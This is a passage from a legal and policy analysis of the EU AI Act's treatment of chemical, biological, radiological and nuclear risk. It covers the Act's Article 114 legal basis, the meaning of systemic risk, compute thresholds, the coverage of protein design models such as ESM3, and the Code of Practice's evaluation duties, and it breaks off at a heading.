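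The CJEU rejected all these arguments. It held that once the conditions for Article 114 are met, safety can be "a decisive factor in the choices to be made", and that the fight against terrorism and serious crime is a general interest that lawmakers may pursue. Firearms endanger the public as well as their users, so public safety is essential to any rules on trading them. In reply to Poland, the Court said that harmonisation can include banning a product outright. The directive banned some weapons so that others could still circulate to a limited degree. The Court also rejected the Czech arguments on proportionality, legal certainty and discrimination, according to eucrim's *CJEU Rules on Public Security Measure within EU Competence*.

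The judgment is good authority for the AI Act's legal basis, with two reservations. The Court relied heavily on the 2017 directive being an amendment to an existing market law, which lawmakers may adapt when circumstances change. The AI Act had no predecessor, so its defenders would have to show the obstacles to trade directly. The Court also did not mention Article 4(2) in its reasoning on conferral. The Czech argument on this point failed along with the rest of the plea, but the Court did not say why, and a government could try it again in a case about weapons of mass destruction.

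### How product-safety law works

Since 1985 the EU has regulated many dangerous products by making the manufacturer responsible for the finished product and stating the essential requirements in general terms. The law on toys, for example, requires that a toy not choke a small child, but it does not specify how large the toy's parts must be.

Technical standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, supply the measurements. If a manufacturer follows an officially recognised standard, its toy gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that the authorities must assume the toy meets the requirement unless they can show that it does not. A manufacturer that does not follow the standard may still sell the toy, but must prove by other means that it is safe.

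No government approves the toy in advance. The manufacturer checks it (for some products the law requires an outside testing body), signs a declaration and attaches the CE marking. Every member state must then let the toy in. National market surveillance authorities take samples from shops and demand documents. If they find a danger, they can order the manufacturer to fix the toy, withdraw it from shops or recall it from buyers. They also warn the other member states so that the toy does not go back on sale there.

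The AI Act follows this method closely for high-risk systems and only in part for general-purpose models. For those models, it keeps a responsible company (the provider) and general requirements, but does not define, for example, how much help with a pathogen is too much.

Until European standards exist, the Act lets providers rely on the Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code with contributions from companies, civil society and governments, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The Act reserves the presumption of conformity for the standards, so signing the Code gives a company a strong argument that it complies, but less protection than a toymaker gets from following a standard.

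General-purpose models need no CE marking, declaration of conformity or outside testing body. National authorities in the 27 member states supervise toys, whereas the Commission alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models, though national authorities can ask it to act. This makes sense for a market with few providers, each offering much the same model in every country. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, as an authority could with a toy, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

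Most product-safety law deals with products that fail, such as a toy that breaks or a lift that falls. An AI model that correctly teaches a novice to grow a virus has not failed in that sense, and the danger comes from its user. The EU's rules on goods that people can use as weapons are a closer precedent for this kind of danger.

### Older rules on weapons-relevant goods

The EU has controlled such goods for decades, mostly under its powers over trade and the market.

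| Instrument | Legal basis | What it controls | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms Directive (1991, tightened in 2017) | Article 114 TFEU | Who may acquire, possess and move civilian firearms, with bans on some types | Armed forces, police and public authorities |
| Regulation 2019/1148 on explosives precursors | Article 114 TFEU | Sale to the public of chemicals that can go into home-made explosives | Professional users may still buy them |
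| Regulation 2021/821 on dual-use items | Article 207 TFEU, on trade with the rest of the world | Export of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and related services | Most trade within the EU |
| Euratom safeguards | Euratom Treaty, Articles 77 to 85 | Whether nuclear material stays in its declared use | Material for defence |
| European Biotech Act (proposal) | Articles 114, 168(4) and 173(3) TFEU | Sale of biotechnology products with potential for misuse | Not yet law |

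The rules on explosives precursors are the closest parallel to the AI Act's CBRN duties. Most buyers of these chemicals have an innocent purpose, but a few might not, and the seller is the first person who could notice. The regulation bars the public from buying the most sensitive chemicals above set concentrations, unless their country runs a licensing system. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions to a national contact point within 24 hours, and national police then investigate. Companies thus have duties under EU market law, while the state remains responsible for security work.

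Export control rests on a different power. Only the EU can set trade policy towards non-EU countries, and in 1995 the Court held, in a case about the German company Werner, that export controls remain part of trade policy even when their aims concern security and foreign policy. National authorities still decide on most individual licences. The dual-use regulation can also apply to items that are not on its control list, if they might contribute to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would do little, however, if a French company's chatbot helped a user in France develop such weapons, because nothing would be exported.

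Nuclear material has its own treaty, the Euratom Treaty of 1957, which requires the Commission to satisfy itself that the material is not diverted from the use its holder has declared. Operators keep accounts of the material, and Commission inspectors have access to the sites, records and staff. If an operator breaks the rules, the Commission can go as far as taking the material away. For more than sixty years, an EU executive body has inspected installations that hold weapons-usable material, which makes the AI Office's role seem less unusual.

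Under Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty, the safeguards do not cover material that is undergoing special processing for defence needs, or that a state has afterwards stored in a military establishment under an operational plan. Commission inspectors therefore visit the civil power stations of France, the only EU member with nuclear weapons, but not its weapons programme. In 2005, after the Commission sued the United Kingdom over the dismantling of a research reactor at a naval college in Greenwich, the Court held more broadly that the treaty does not cover military uses of nuclear energy at all.

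Article 84 is easier to apply than the AI Act's military exclusion because it depends on where the material is and what is physically being done to it. An inspector can check both, whereas a company's purpose in marketing software is harder to establish.

Critics of the AI Act can also draw an argument from Euratom. When governments wanted a European body to supervise nuclear material, they wrote that power into a treaty, and they never did the same for biological or chemical weapons. The rules on firearms and precursors weaken this argument by showing that the EU can regulate dangerous goods without a special treaty, though both deal with weapons that kill on a smaller scale.

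### The proposed Biotech Act

The European Commission's most recent proposal in this area, the *European Biotech Act* (2025), extends the method to biology. It is mainly meant to make European health biotechnology more competitive, but it also contains biosecurity rules, justified on both economic and security grounds. The stated reason is that member states have different rules, or none, on screening products such as the synthetic DNA of dangerous pathogens, which raises companies' costs, puts careful sellers at a disadvantage and weakens prevention.

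White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* describes an EU framework for "biotechnology products of concern", with mandatory screening, recordkeeping and reporting. The framework would complement the AI Act, which covers advice from a model, by covering some of the materials a person needs to act on that advice.

The European Commission's *Subsidiarity Grid* (2025), which explains why the EU should act, cites Article 114 and treaty articles on public health and industrial competitiveness, none of which concerns defence. It lists biosecurity among the high standards that the law should safeguard. The Council of the European Union's *European Biotech Act I Regulation* (2026), a note that prepared a debate among health ministers, describes the biosecurity part as "harmonising currently divergent national rules and reinforcing European biodefence capabilities". Harmonising the rules for DNA sellers fits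 Article 114 well, but biodefence is much closer to what Article 4(2) leaves to the member states. A government opposed to the proposal could quote the note's reference to biodefence.

The regulation was still a proposal in October 2026. In June, ministers agreed a position on a companion directive but held only a first debate on the regulation, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive and opens discussions*. Proposed changes to the Parliament's draft report are numbered up to at least 857, according to the European Parliament's *Amendments 603*.

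OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports that a committee of Austria's Federal Council, the upper house of its parliament, discussed the proposal on 7 October. All parties broadly welcomed its aims. Andreas Spanring of the right-wing Freedom Party cited a joint statement in which the Austrian states warn that giving the Commission ever more powers risks an "erosion of competences" at the expense of member states and regions. The warning concerns the regulation in general rather than its biosecurity part.

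### The argument for duties on CBRN risk

The case that Article 114 also supports the AI Act's CBRN duties has five premises:

1. Providers offer general-purpose models across the EU market.
2. Without a common law, member states would probably regulate these models differently, and this would obstruct trade.
3. The AI Act prevents such obstacles by setting the same rules everywhere.
4. Lawmakers may choose those rules partly to keep people from getting help with weapons.
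5. The duties are proportionate to that aim.

It is hard to deny that models are on the market. The CBRN duties apply to the company that supplies a model, much as the precursor rules apply to the shop, so they regulate supply even if, as a critic could say, the danger lies in information, which is not a product. The Act also counts free supply in the course of a commercial activity as supply on the market, which covers commercial providers that give their models away.

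The premise most open to challenge is that member states would regulate models differently. Recital 3 of the Act says that some member states had already explored national rules to make AI trustworthy and safe, but it mentions none on weapons. Italy is the clearest case of a country acting alone. Its data protection authority restricted ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, which showed how quickly one country can lose a service that the others still have, but the authority's concern was privacy. If no government was about to pass a law on chatbots and pathogens, a critic can ask what obstacle to trade between member states the CBRN duties remove.

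One reply comes from the firearms judgment, in which the CJEU referred to divergent national measures on "a product or a class of products". This suggests that lawmakers need to show likely obstacles to trade for general-purpose models as a whole, not for each risk. The Court also applied the test loosely. It upheld new bans in the highest category of firearms, although the trade problems it cited concerned the lower categories, where countries classified the same weapons differently, and the paperwork for travelling with a gun. The CBRN duties also differ from the ashtray ban in the tobacco case, because they apply to a product that does cross borders.

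The Act is less clear about free movement for models than EU law is for toys. Recital 1 stops member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of "AI systems" unless the Act allows it, but does not mention models. The Court annulled the 1998 tobacco directive partly because it did not guarantee that products which met its rules could circulate. Governments also keep their national security powers, so one of them might still ban a particular model. However, the same recital promises free movement for "AI-based goods and services", which is broad enough to include models, and the Commission's sole power to enforce the duties on models makes it unlikely that 27 national authorities will interpret them differently. The Court also did not require perfect free movement for firearms.

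If a law has two purposes, the Court looks for the predominant one and requires the legal basis that fits it. A critic could therefore argue that the CBRN duties need a different legal basis, because they are mainly about preventing mass murder and their link to trade is incidental. This argument would be strong against a separate law that dealt only with weapons risk from AI. It is weaker against the AI Act, which covers uses of AI from job applications to deepfakes and whose main purpose is a common market for AI. A separate law could still rely on the Court's statement that safety may be decisive, but it would need much better evidence of obstacles to trade.

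The duties on models are vulnerable on proportionality because lawmakers added that chapter late, so the impact assessment for the 2021 proposal did not examine them. The Czech Republic made a similar complaint about the firearms directive, which had no impact assessment. The CJEU replied that lawmakers can do without one in a particular situation if they have enough other information, and found that they did, including nine studies and a public consultation.

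The Court also gives lawmakers wide discretion on complex questions and will overturn their choice only if it is "manifestly inappropriate". But lawmakers must be able to show the basic facts on which they relied, so the Parliament and the Council would have to point to what they knew in 2024 about models and weapons. The 2025 laboratory trial, with its largely negative result, came too late to count against them, because the Court judges a law by the information available when it was adopted. The trial could matter if the EU amends the duties.

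On balance the argument holds, mainly because the Court assesses such laws as a whole and gives lawmakers wide discretion. The objection most likely to concern a judge is the lack of national rules on weapons risk.

Critics of the military exclusion mostly dispute how far the Act should reach into security, rather than whether Article 114 supports the duties on models. A government can no longer ask the Court directly to annul the original Act, because the deadline passed a little over two months after publication in July 2024. A company can still challenge the legal basis indirectly, by contesting a Commission fine or an order to change a model in the EU courts and arguing that the Act itself is invalid. This became realistic only when enforcement began. A large fine would give a company reason to try, but if it won, it might face separate rules in each member state.

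## Systemic risk: the legal definition and the models it covers

The AI Act's CBRN duties apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", so this term determines which companies must test their models for weapons risk. The definition in Article 3(65) also ties weapons risk to the internal market, and lawyers disagree about most parts of it.

### The wording of Article 3(65)

The AI Act's official definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describes a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk has "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It also "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from a model's developer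 through the companies that build products on it to the people who use them.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises whenever the best models improve.

It is less clear when a risk is "specific to" such capabilities. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish three readings in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. If the phrase refers to a category of risk, such as help with bioterrorism, almost nothing qualifies, because older models present the same categories of risk. If it refers to the level of risk, a risk qualifies when it is much higher in the most advanced models than in others. CBRN risk is one of their examples, provided the newest models give attackers considerably more uplift. On the third reading, the capability only has to be present in advanced models,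 even if older models share it, so ordinary text generation would be enough.

Hacker and his co-authors would like a broader law, but they conclude that the second reading prevails. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, which is a matter of degree, and Recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities. The third reading also fits poorly with a law that identifies high-impact capabilities through benchmarks and computing power.

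Under the second reading, the relevant evidence is a comparison between newer and older models, which the 2025 laboratory trial did not include. Rodriguez and colleagues came closer to one by reporting that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in that trial.

On this reading, if older or cheaper models catch up with the frontier in biology, the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models, even though more people can get dangerous help. Hacker and colleagues call a version of this the "moving target problem", in which a model loses its classification because better ones appear, while its own risks stay the same. A relative standard makes some sense for weapons risk, because one more model adds little if anyone can already download an equally helpful one. But a rule based only on what each new model adds may leave nobody responsible for the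 help that all the existing models provide together.

### The market and public security

The condition about the Union market is the most obvious link to Article 114 TFEU. On a narrow reading, a risk must cause economic damage to meet it. Hacker and colleagues reject this reading as outdated. They argue that law has shaped the EU market and built fundamental rights into it, so serious harm to those rights also harms the market. They admit that the wording is not conclusive, because it seems to require a separate effect on the market.

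The dispute matters a great deal for discrimination or disinformation, whose economic effects are hard to show. It matters less for a contagious pathogen, because an epidemic that closed factories and borders would damage the internal market on any reading. A chemical attack on the scale of the one in Tokyo in 1995 is a harder case, because it could do terrible harm to a city without noticeably affecting trade between member states.

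The definition lists public security among the affected interests but does not mention national security. National security is a ground for excluding systems from the Act under Article 2(3), whereas public security is part of the reason for subjecting some models to extra duties. This wording matches the division of powers in the treaties.

The difference between public and national security matters less here than the wording suggests, because a deliberate epidemic would threaten both. Article 3(65) does not exclude a risk merely because it also concerns a national intelligence service. The definition also lists public health and safety, so a company that argued that bioterrorism is purely a national security matter would still have to explain why an epidemic is not a harm to public health.

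### CBRN risk in Recital 110

Recital 110, reproduced in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu, mentions weapons, but Article 3(65) does not. The recital refers to CBRN risks "such as the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered", including for developing, designing, acquiring or using weapons. It attributes its list of risks to "international approaches", and so presents CBRN risk as one that others had already identified.

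The phrase about barriers to entry is close to the idea of uplift. It focuses on people who could not build a weapon before but might with a model's help. A model that made an expert's weapon deadlier would not lower barriers to entry, although the words "such as" allow for that risk too. This matters for biological design tools, which are mostly useful to experts.

Recital 110 also lists factors that make a systemic risk larger or smaller, including the model's reach, its access to tools, how its developer releases it and how easily someone could remove its guardrails (the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests). Misuse for weapons depends on these factors. The recital is not binding, but it would be strange for the Court of Justice to read the definition so narrowly that it excluded the lawmakers' own example.

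### What the term meant before

"Systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the danger that one institution's failure brings down others. Hacker and colleagues trace it from studies of the bank runs of the 1930s to the financial crisis of 2008, after which it became firmly established in EU law. In 2010 the EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board to monitor financial stability. The board's founding regulation defined systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have serious consequences for the internal market and the real economy. The mention of the internal market resembles Article 3(65), but in finance the harm starts with a breakdown inside the system and spreads along the debts and contracts between its members.

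*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) explains how the AI Act departs from the financial concept of systemic risk. Financial systemic risk is internal to the system, whereas much of the risk from AI models is external and arises when people use them in society. For example, someone could use a chatbot to prepare an attack even if no part of the AI industry has failed and the model works perfectly.

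The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, a law on online platforms, is more closely related to the AI Act. Its rules on systemic risk cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess risks in four areas, which Hacker and colleagues describe as illegal content, fundamental rights, civic life (including elections and public security), and harms to health and to minors. The law lists these risks but does not define "systemic risk".

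| | Financial regulation | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the risk starts | Disruption within the financial system | Design, operation or use of a very large platform | High-impact capabilities of a model |
| How it spreads | From one institution to others | Among users | Down the value chain, into products built on the model |
| Who has duties | Depends on the financial law in question | Platforms with 45 million or more monthly users | Providers of the most advanced models |
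| Market impact in the definition | Yes | No definition, and no such condition | Yes |

Both digital laws rest on Article 114, but only the AI Act includes an effect on the market in its definition of systemic risk, so the legal basis did not oblige lawmakers to include that condition. An Article 114 law must, as a whole, help the market work, but it can address risks that are not market risks.

The financial meaning of systemic risk now overlaps with the AI Act's. In June 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board (2026) issued a formal warning about systemic cyber risks from the most advanced AI models. Given its mandate, the board is presumably concerned that AI could cause the first in a chain of financial failures.

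### One attacker and one model

In the standard CBRN scenario, one person or a small group gets help from one model. The phrase "propagated at scale across the value chain" fits this scenario badly if it describes the harm, because the harm from a successful attack would spread from person to person or through the air of a station, without passing through any software supplier.

The propagation requirement fits much better as a description of the risk, which is grammatically what has to propagate. If a model will explain a dangerous procedure to anyone who phrases the question cleverly, every product that runs on the model inherits that weakness unless the company behind the product adds its own safeguards. Many thousands of people then have the same chance to misuse the model, and the probability that at least one of them will do so rises with each new product. The risk would materialise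 through a single attacker, but it is systemic because the same help is available through every unprotected product at once.

Almost every general-purpose model satisfies the condition, since the definition requires only that the risk *can* propagate, and the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that other companies can integrate into a variety of products. A company that offers its model only through its own chatbot could object that there is no chain of products, but the objection is weak for the same reasons.

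The scale of the harm is a better test of whether the term "systemic risk" fits. Hacker and colleagues compare definitions from finance, complexity science and nuclear safety and find four common features: large scale, collective harm beyond the sum of individual injuries, harm that may be irreversible, and effects that cascade unpredictably. A contagious pathogen has all four. A nerve agent released in one building has perhaps one, since the deaths are irreversible but the attack does not spread. A radiological device falls in between, because it could make part of a city unusable without causing harm elsewhere.

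The label therefore suits biological weapons well and the other kinds less well. A government or company that wanted to exclude chemical risk would still have to address Recital 110, which names chemical risks and, in a separate item, includes events that affect no more than a single city. The European Commission takes a broad view in its published FAQ, which describes systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact, and gives lowering barriers to chemical or biological weapons as an example.

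Carey's main objection is that the term is too loose. He argues that lawmakers used "systemic risk" as a stand-in for their own uncertainty about general-purpose models, which gives the appearance of regulation while leaving open whether the risks exist and what they are. Companies then make much of the decision, because they have to assess risks that the law has not clearly specified. He also objects that the Act treats a model as either having systemic risk or not, which abandons the graduated approach it takes elsewhere.

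The criticism is fair for vague items such as negative effects on society. It is weaker for CBRN risk, which Recital 110 names and the Code of Practice includes in its short list of risks that every signatory must assess. The classification is also less crude than Carey suggests, because under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider's measures should be proportionate to the risks of its model. The remaining uncertainty is mostly factual, about how much models help people cause CBRN harm, and a sharper definition would not remove it.

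### How a model gets the label

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classified as one with systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act.

Because nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). A common rule of thumb for estimating this total is to multiply the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, then by six. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion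 parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold.

A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold or learning that it will. Since developers reserve computing power long in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. The AI Office can therefore learn about a model before even its developer knows what it can do in biology.

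Hacker and colleagues doubt that computing power is a good measure. Developers have found ways to get more capability from less computation, and a small model embedded in critical infrastructure may do more damage than a huge one that few people use. The Commission itself calls training compute an imperfect proxy. For deciding which models are general-purpose, it defends the measure as a number that providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the Act as of 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25 and marks no change by the Digital Omnibus.

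#### Whether capability is enough

Article 51 appears to require only high-impact capabilities for a model to be classified as having systemic risk, but Hacker and colleagues argue that the model must also present a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, they argue, every leading model would count as dangerous, even one with near-perfect guardrails.

In its guidelines, the Commission takes a position in between. A model gets the label as soon as it has the capabilities, and its provider's duties start then. Under Article 52(2), however, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission agrees with Hacker and his co-authors that such cases can exist, but rejects their example because it does not accept safeguards as a reason to remove the label. In its view, a model with good safeguards still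 poses the risk, and the safeguards are how the provider meets its duty to reduce it.

In practice, the two views differ mainly in who has the burden of proof. If Hacker and colleagues are right, the Commission should have to establish that a model presents a systemic risk. Under the guidelines, the company has to show that its model does not, and must comply in the meantime. The Commission's view is more convincing for CBRN risk, because someone may find a way around a model's filters, or steal the model and remove them. Recital 110 lists the removal of guardrails among the things that affect the risk. If filters exempted a model from the duties, nobody would have to keep testing whether the filters worked.

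A company might have a better case if its model lacked the dangerous knowledge, for example if the developer had left virology out of the training data, because this would be a characteristic of the model itself. But leaving out virology would address only biological risk, and the same model might still be good at finding weaknesses in computer systems.

#### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if it was trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the types of input and output, the results of capability tests, and the number of business and private users. According to the Commission, the model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive. A company may ask for a reassessment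 after six months if it has new reasons.

Suppose that a small company trains a chatbot model with 3 × 10^24 operations, mostly on scientific papers, and the model gives better advice on viruses than the largest commercial ones. Its compute would trigger neither the presumption nor the duty to notify. The AI Office, or a panel member who had seen the test results, would have to notice the model. The Commission could then designate it without much legal difficulty, because a chatbot that can discuss anything is plainly a general-purpose model.

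### Biological design models

The Commission can designate only general-purpose models as posing systemic risk. This excludes some models that worry biosecurity specialists, possibly including some of those with the most biological knowledge.

The best-known test case is ESM3, a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. A user gives ESM3 part of the information about a protein's sequence, shape or function, and the model fills in the rest. Scientists can use it to screen thousands of variants on a computer before making any in a laboratory. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download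 for research. The versions with 7 and 98 billion parameters are available only through the company's service, which filters requests for safety.

#### The generality requirement

Article 3(63) requires a general-purpose model to display "significant generality" and to competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Act does not specify whether a wide range of tasks within one science is enough.

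Under the guidelines' indicative test, the Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. The draft had used 10^22, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because the smaller models it had looked at came from academic or non-profit groups and were not typical of those the Act should cover.

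The Commission chose these outputs because a model that produces language can communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in its view no other type of output gives such a wide range of abilities. A large model can meet the test and still not be general-purpose, for example if it only transcribes speech. A model that fails the test may still qualify if, "exceptionally", it shows the required generality. The Commission's examples of models outside the rules include large ones for playing chess and for modelling weather or physical systems.

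It is uncertain whether ESM3 passes the computing part. Qureshi and colleagues write that the smallest version took 1.07 × 10^24 operations, while Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, gives 10^24 for the largest. Hopkins is probably right. The rule of thumb gives only about 6 × 10^21 for the small version, using the 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens that Qureshi and colleagues report, and roughly 5 × 10^23 for the largest version's 98 billion parameters. If Hopkins is right, the small version is well below even the 10^23 line. Qureshi and colleagues chose to study that version because anyone can copy it and run it without filters.

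#### The case for coverage

Melissa Hopkins, a policy adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, proposes two ways to cover such models without changing the law. The first is to accept that proteins are a language, since the guidelines do not specify "human language" and ESM3 processes and generates amino acid sequences much as a chatbot does words. The second is to use the exception for models with significant generality, since ESM3 stores extensive biological knowledge and works across sequence, structure and function.

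Qureshi and colleagues add arguments from the Act itself. Under Recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training should count as general, and even the smallest version of ESM3 has more than a billion. Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of an input or output type, so lawmakers clearly had biology in mind. Recital 110 addresses help with weapons development, and Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier.

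The argument about language is the weakest of these, because the guidelines explain the criterion by the ability to communicate and reason, and mention speech in the same passage. A protein sequence communicates nothing to a user who cannot interpret it. Qureshi and his co-authors themselves conclude that the guidelines mean human language. Recital 98 offers stronger support, but read literally it would also make a sufficiently large weather model a general-purpose one.

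The reference to biological sequences in Annex XIII shows that lawmakers expected some models with systemic risk to handle such data. But the annex applies only to models that are already general-purpose, and a chatbot that can also read DNA would fit the reference just as well as ESM3 does. Hopkins also suggests that narrow biological models should qualify because one model's output can serve as another's input. This goes too far, since the same is true of most software and the Act classifies each model separately.

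#### The case against

The simplest objection to classing ESM3 as a general-purpose model is that protein design, in all its forms, is one kind of work. ESM3 cannot translate a letter or summarise a contract. Recital 99, which describes typical general-purpose models, mentions text, audio, images and video. The guidelines exclude a model that writes songs with lyrics if that is all it does well, and ESM3 does not produce human language at all.

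The evidence of danger is also thinner for biological models than for chatbots, and it is disputed. Qureshi and his co-authors acknowledge that their ratings of the seven steps are subjective and that no experiment has confirmed them. They also cite Peppin and others, who consider today's biological tools unlikely to add much to real-world risk. Hopkins is mainly concerned about the future. She argues that chatbots could increase the number of people able to attempt an attack, while biological models could make the worst attacks deadlier.

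Under the Commission's current guidelines, ESM3 very probably falls outside the Act's duties on general-purpose models. The Act itself leaves more room for interpretation, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on the point. A company providing a similar model could reasonably decide that the duties do not apply to it, and the Commission would have to contradict its own guidelines to prove otherwise.

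The largest version of ESM3 used about a tenth of the training compute above which the Act presumes systemic risk (10^25 floating-point operations). Even if the Commission accepted that ESM3 was general-purpose, it would therefore have to designate it as equivalent to the most advanced models. ESM3 is far below those models in general ability, so the Commission would have to compare it with other models that handle biological data. Annex XIII seems to allow this because it refers to separate thresholds for each type of input and output.

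#### Ways to close the gap

Qureshi and colleagues consider several remedies. The Commission could designate ESM3 directly, which they call the easiest short-term step. It could also revise the guidelines so that a model able to do a wide range of tasks within one field counts as general-purpose. Lawmakers could amend Article 51 to let the Commission designate dangerous models that are not general-purpose. This would be the most robust solution but also the slowest. The EU could also add such models to its list of export-controlled items, but this would not restrict users inside the EU.

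Revising the guidelines would be quick, but it would stretch the meaning of "general-purpose" considerably, and a company could ask the Court whether the Act supports that reading. An amendment would be legally cleaner and would avoid wrongly implying that a model's danger depends on its versatility. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* favours duties tied to what biological models can do, and warns that the methods developers use to make chatbots safe transfer poorly to these models. If the Act covered ESM3, its provider might therefore have to rely on restricting access, which is impossible for a version that people have already downloaded.

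ESM3 may still come under the Act indirectly. If a chatbot can operate a protein model as a tool, the chatbot's provider has to consider that when assessing risk, because Recital 110 lists access to tools as a factor. This could cover a novice who asks a chatbot to run the protein model, but it would not cover an expert who uses the protein model directly.

In August 2026, the July 2025 document was still the only Commission guidance on the scope of the general-purpose rules listed in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. A change would also take time to affect ESM3. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Act applies only from 2 August 2027 to general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025.

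## What developers must do about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk

Article 55 of the AI Act places four extra duties on providers whose models carry systemic risk. They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against attack. Releasing a model under an open licence does not remove these duties, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

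Article 55 does not mention weapons or specify how a company should test whether its model could help someone make or use them. Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice.

### The Code's wording on CBRN risk

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, such as risks to privacy or critical infrastructure, but they decide which of those their models pose. They cannot leave out CBRN risk on the grounds that a model was not meant for biology.

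The Code's entry on CBRN covers both attacks and accidents that a model enables. It includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved", at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. The second phrase covers a model that makes an expert's weapon deadlier, a case that Recital 110 of the Act does not clearly cover. An accident could be a laboratory releasing a pathogen after following a chatbot's bad advice. The Code does not define how much help counts as "significant".

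The Code also lists "asymmetric impact" among the typical features of systemic risks, meaning that a few people can cause harm disproportionate to their number. This supports treating misuse by one attacker with one chatbot as a systemic risk. The list helps to interpret the Act's definition of systemic risk, but a voluntary code cannot change that definition.

### One model, from training to release

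Suppose a large fictional company, Marelle, has signed the Code and is training a chatbot model, M2, with more than 10^25 operations. Marelle makes nearly all the decisions about M2's CBRN risk, and the AI Office mostly receives documents about them.

| Step | What Marelle decides | What the AI Office sees |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Its general procedures and risk limits | The full text, within five business days of approval |
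| Threat scenarios | How many to write, and in what detail | The risk modelling built on them |
| Evaluation | Which tests to run and which outside testers to use | All relevant results, the methods, and at least five random samples from each test |
| Acceptance | How much risk is acceptable | The criteria and a detailed justification |
| Safeguards | Which ones to use | A description, including their limitations |
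| Model security | Which attackers to defend against | The security goal and the measures taken |
| Serious incidents | Whether M2 was probably involved | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

#### Framework and scenarios

The framework describes how Marelle handles systemic risk in all its models. Marelle must approve it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about M2, and at least two weeks before release. It must include, among other things, an estimate of when one of Marelle's models will exceed the highest risk level any of them has reached so far.

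Marelle then writes scenarios describing how M2 could contribute to harm. One might involve a beginner who wants to grow a virus, and another a trained chemist working alone. The Code calls for an "appropriate" number of scenarios and leaves the choice of scenarios to the company. This choice matters because testers must get at least as much out of the model as the attackers in the scenario could. If Marelle writes no scenario about a state weapons programme, its testers have little reason to measure how much M2 would help experienced scientists.

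#### Evaluation

The Code accepts several kinds of test, including question sets, attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, and human uplift studies like the 2025 laboratory trial. Testers need access to the version of M2 with the fewest safeguards, because a test of the filtered version could miss some of the model's knowledge. Testers should have a doctorate, three years of relevant work or similar experience. They should also have enough time, and Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most risks.

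Marelle must also bring in outside evaluators who do not depend on it financially or otherwise. If it cannot find qualified ones despite an early search, it may go ahead without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The Code exempts a model from outside evaluation if it is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. For CBRN risk, M2 would qualify only if it scored no higher than the older model on relevant benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and posed no materially different threat. The older model need not have passed a full risk assessment if it was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, and Marelle knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. For CBRN risk, this amounts to assuming that models from before mid-2025 are safe enough, which the 2025 laboratory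 trial supports only weakly.

#### Acceptable risk

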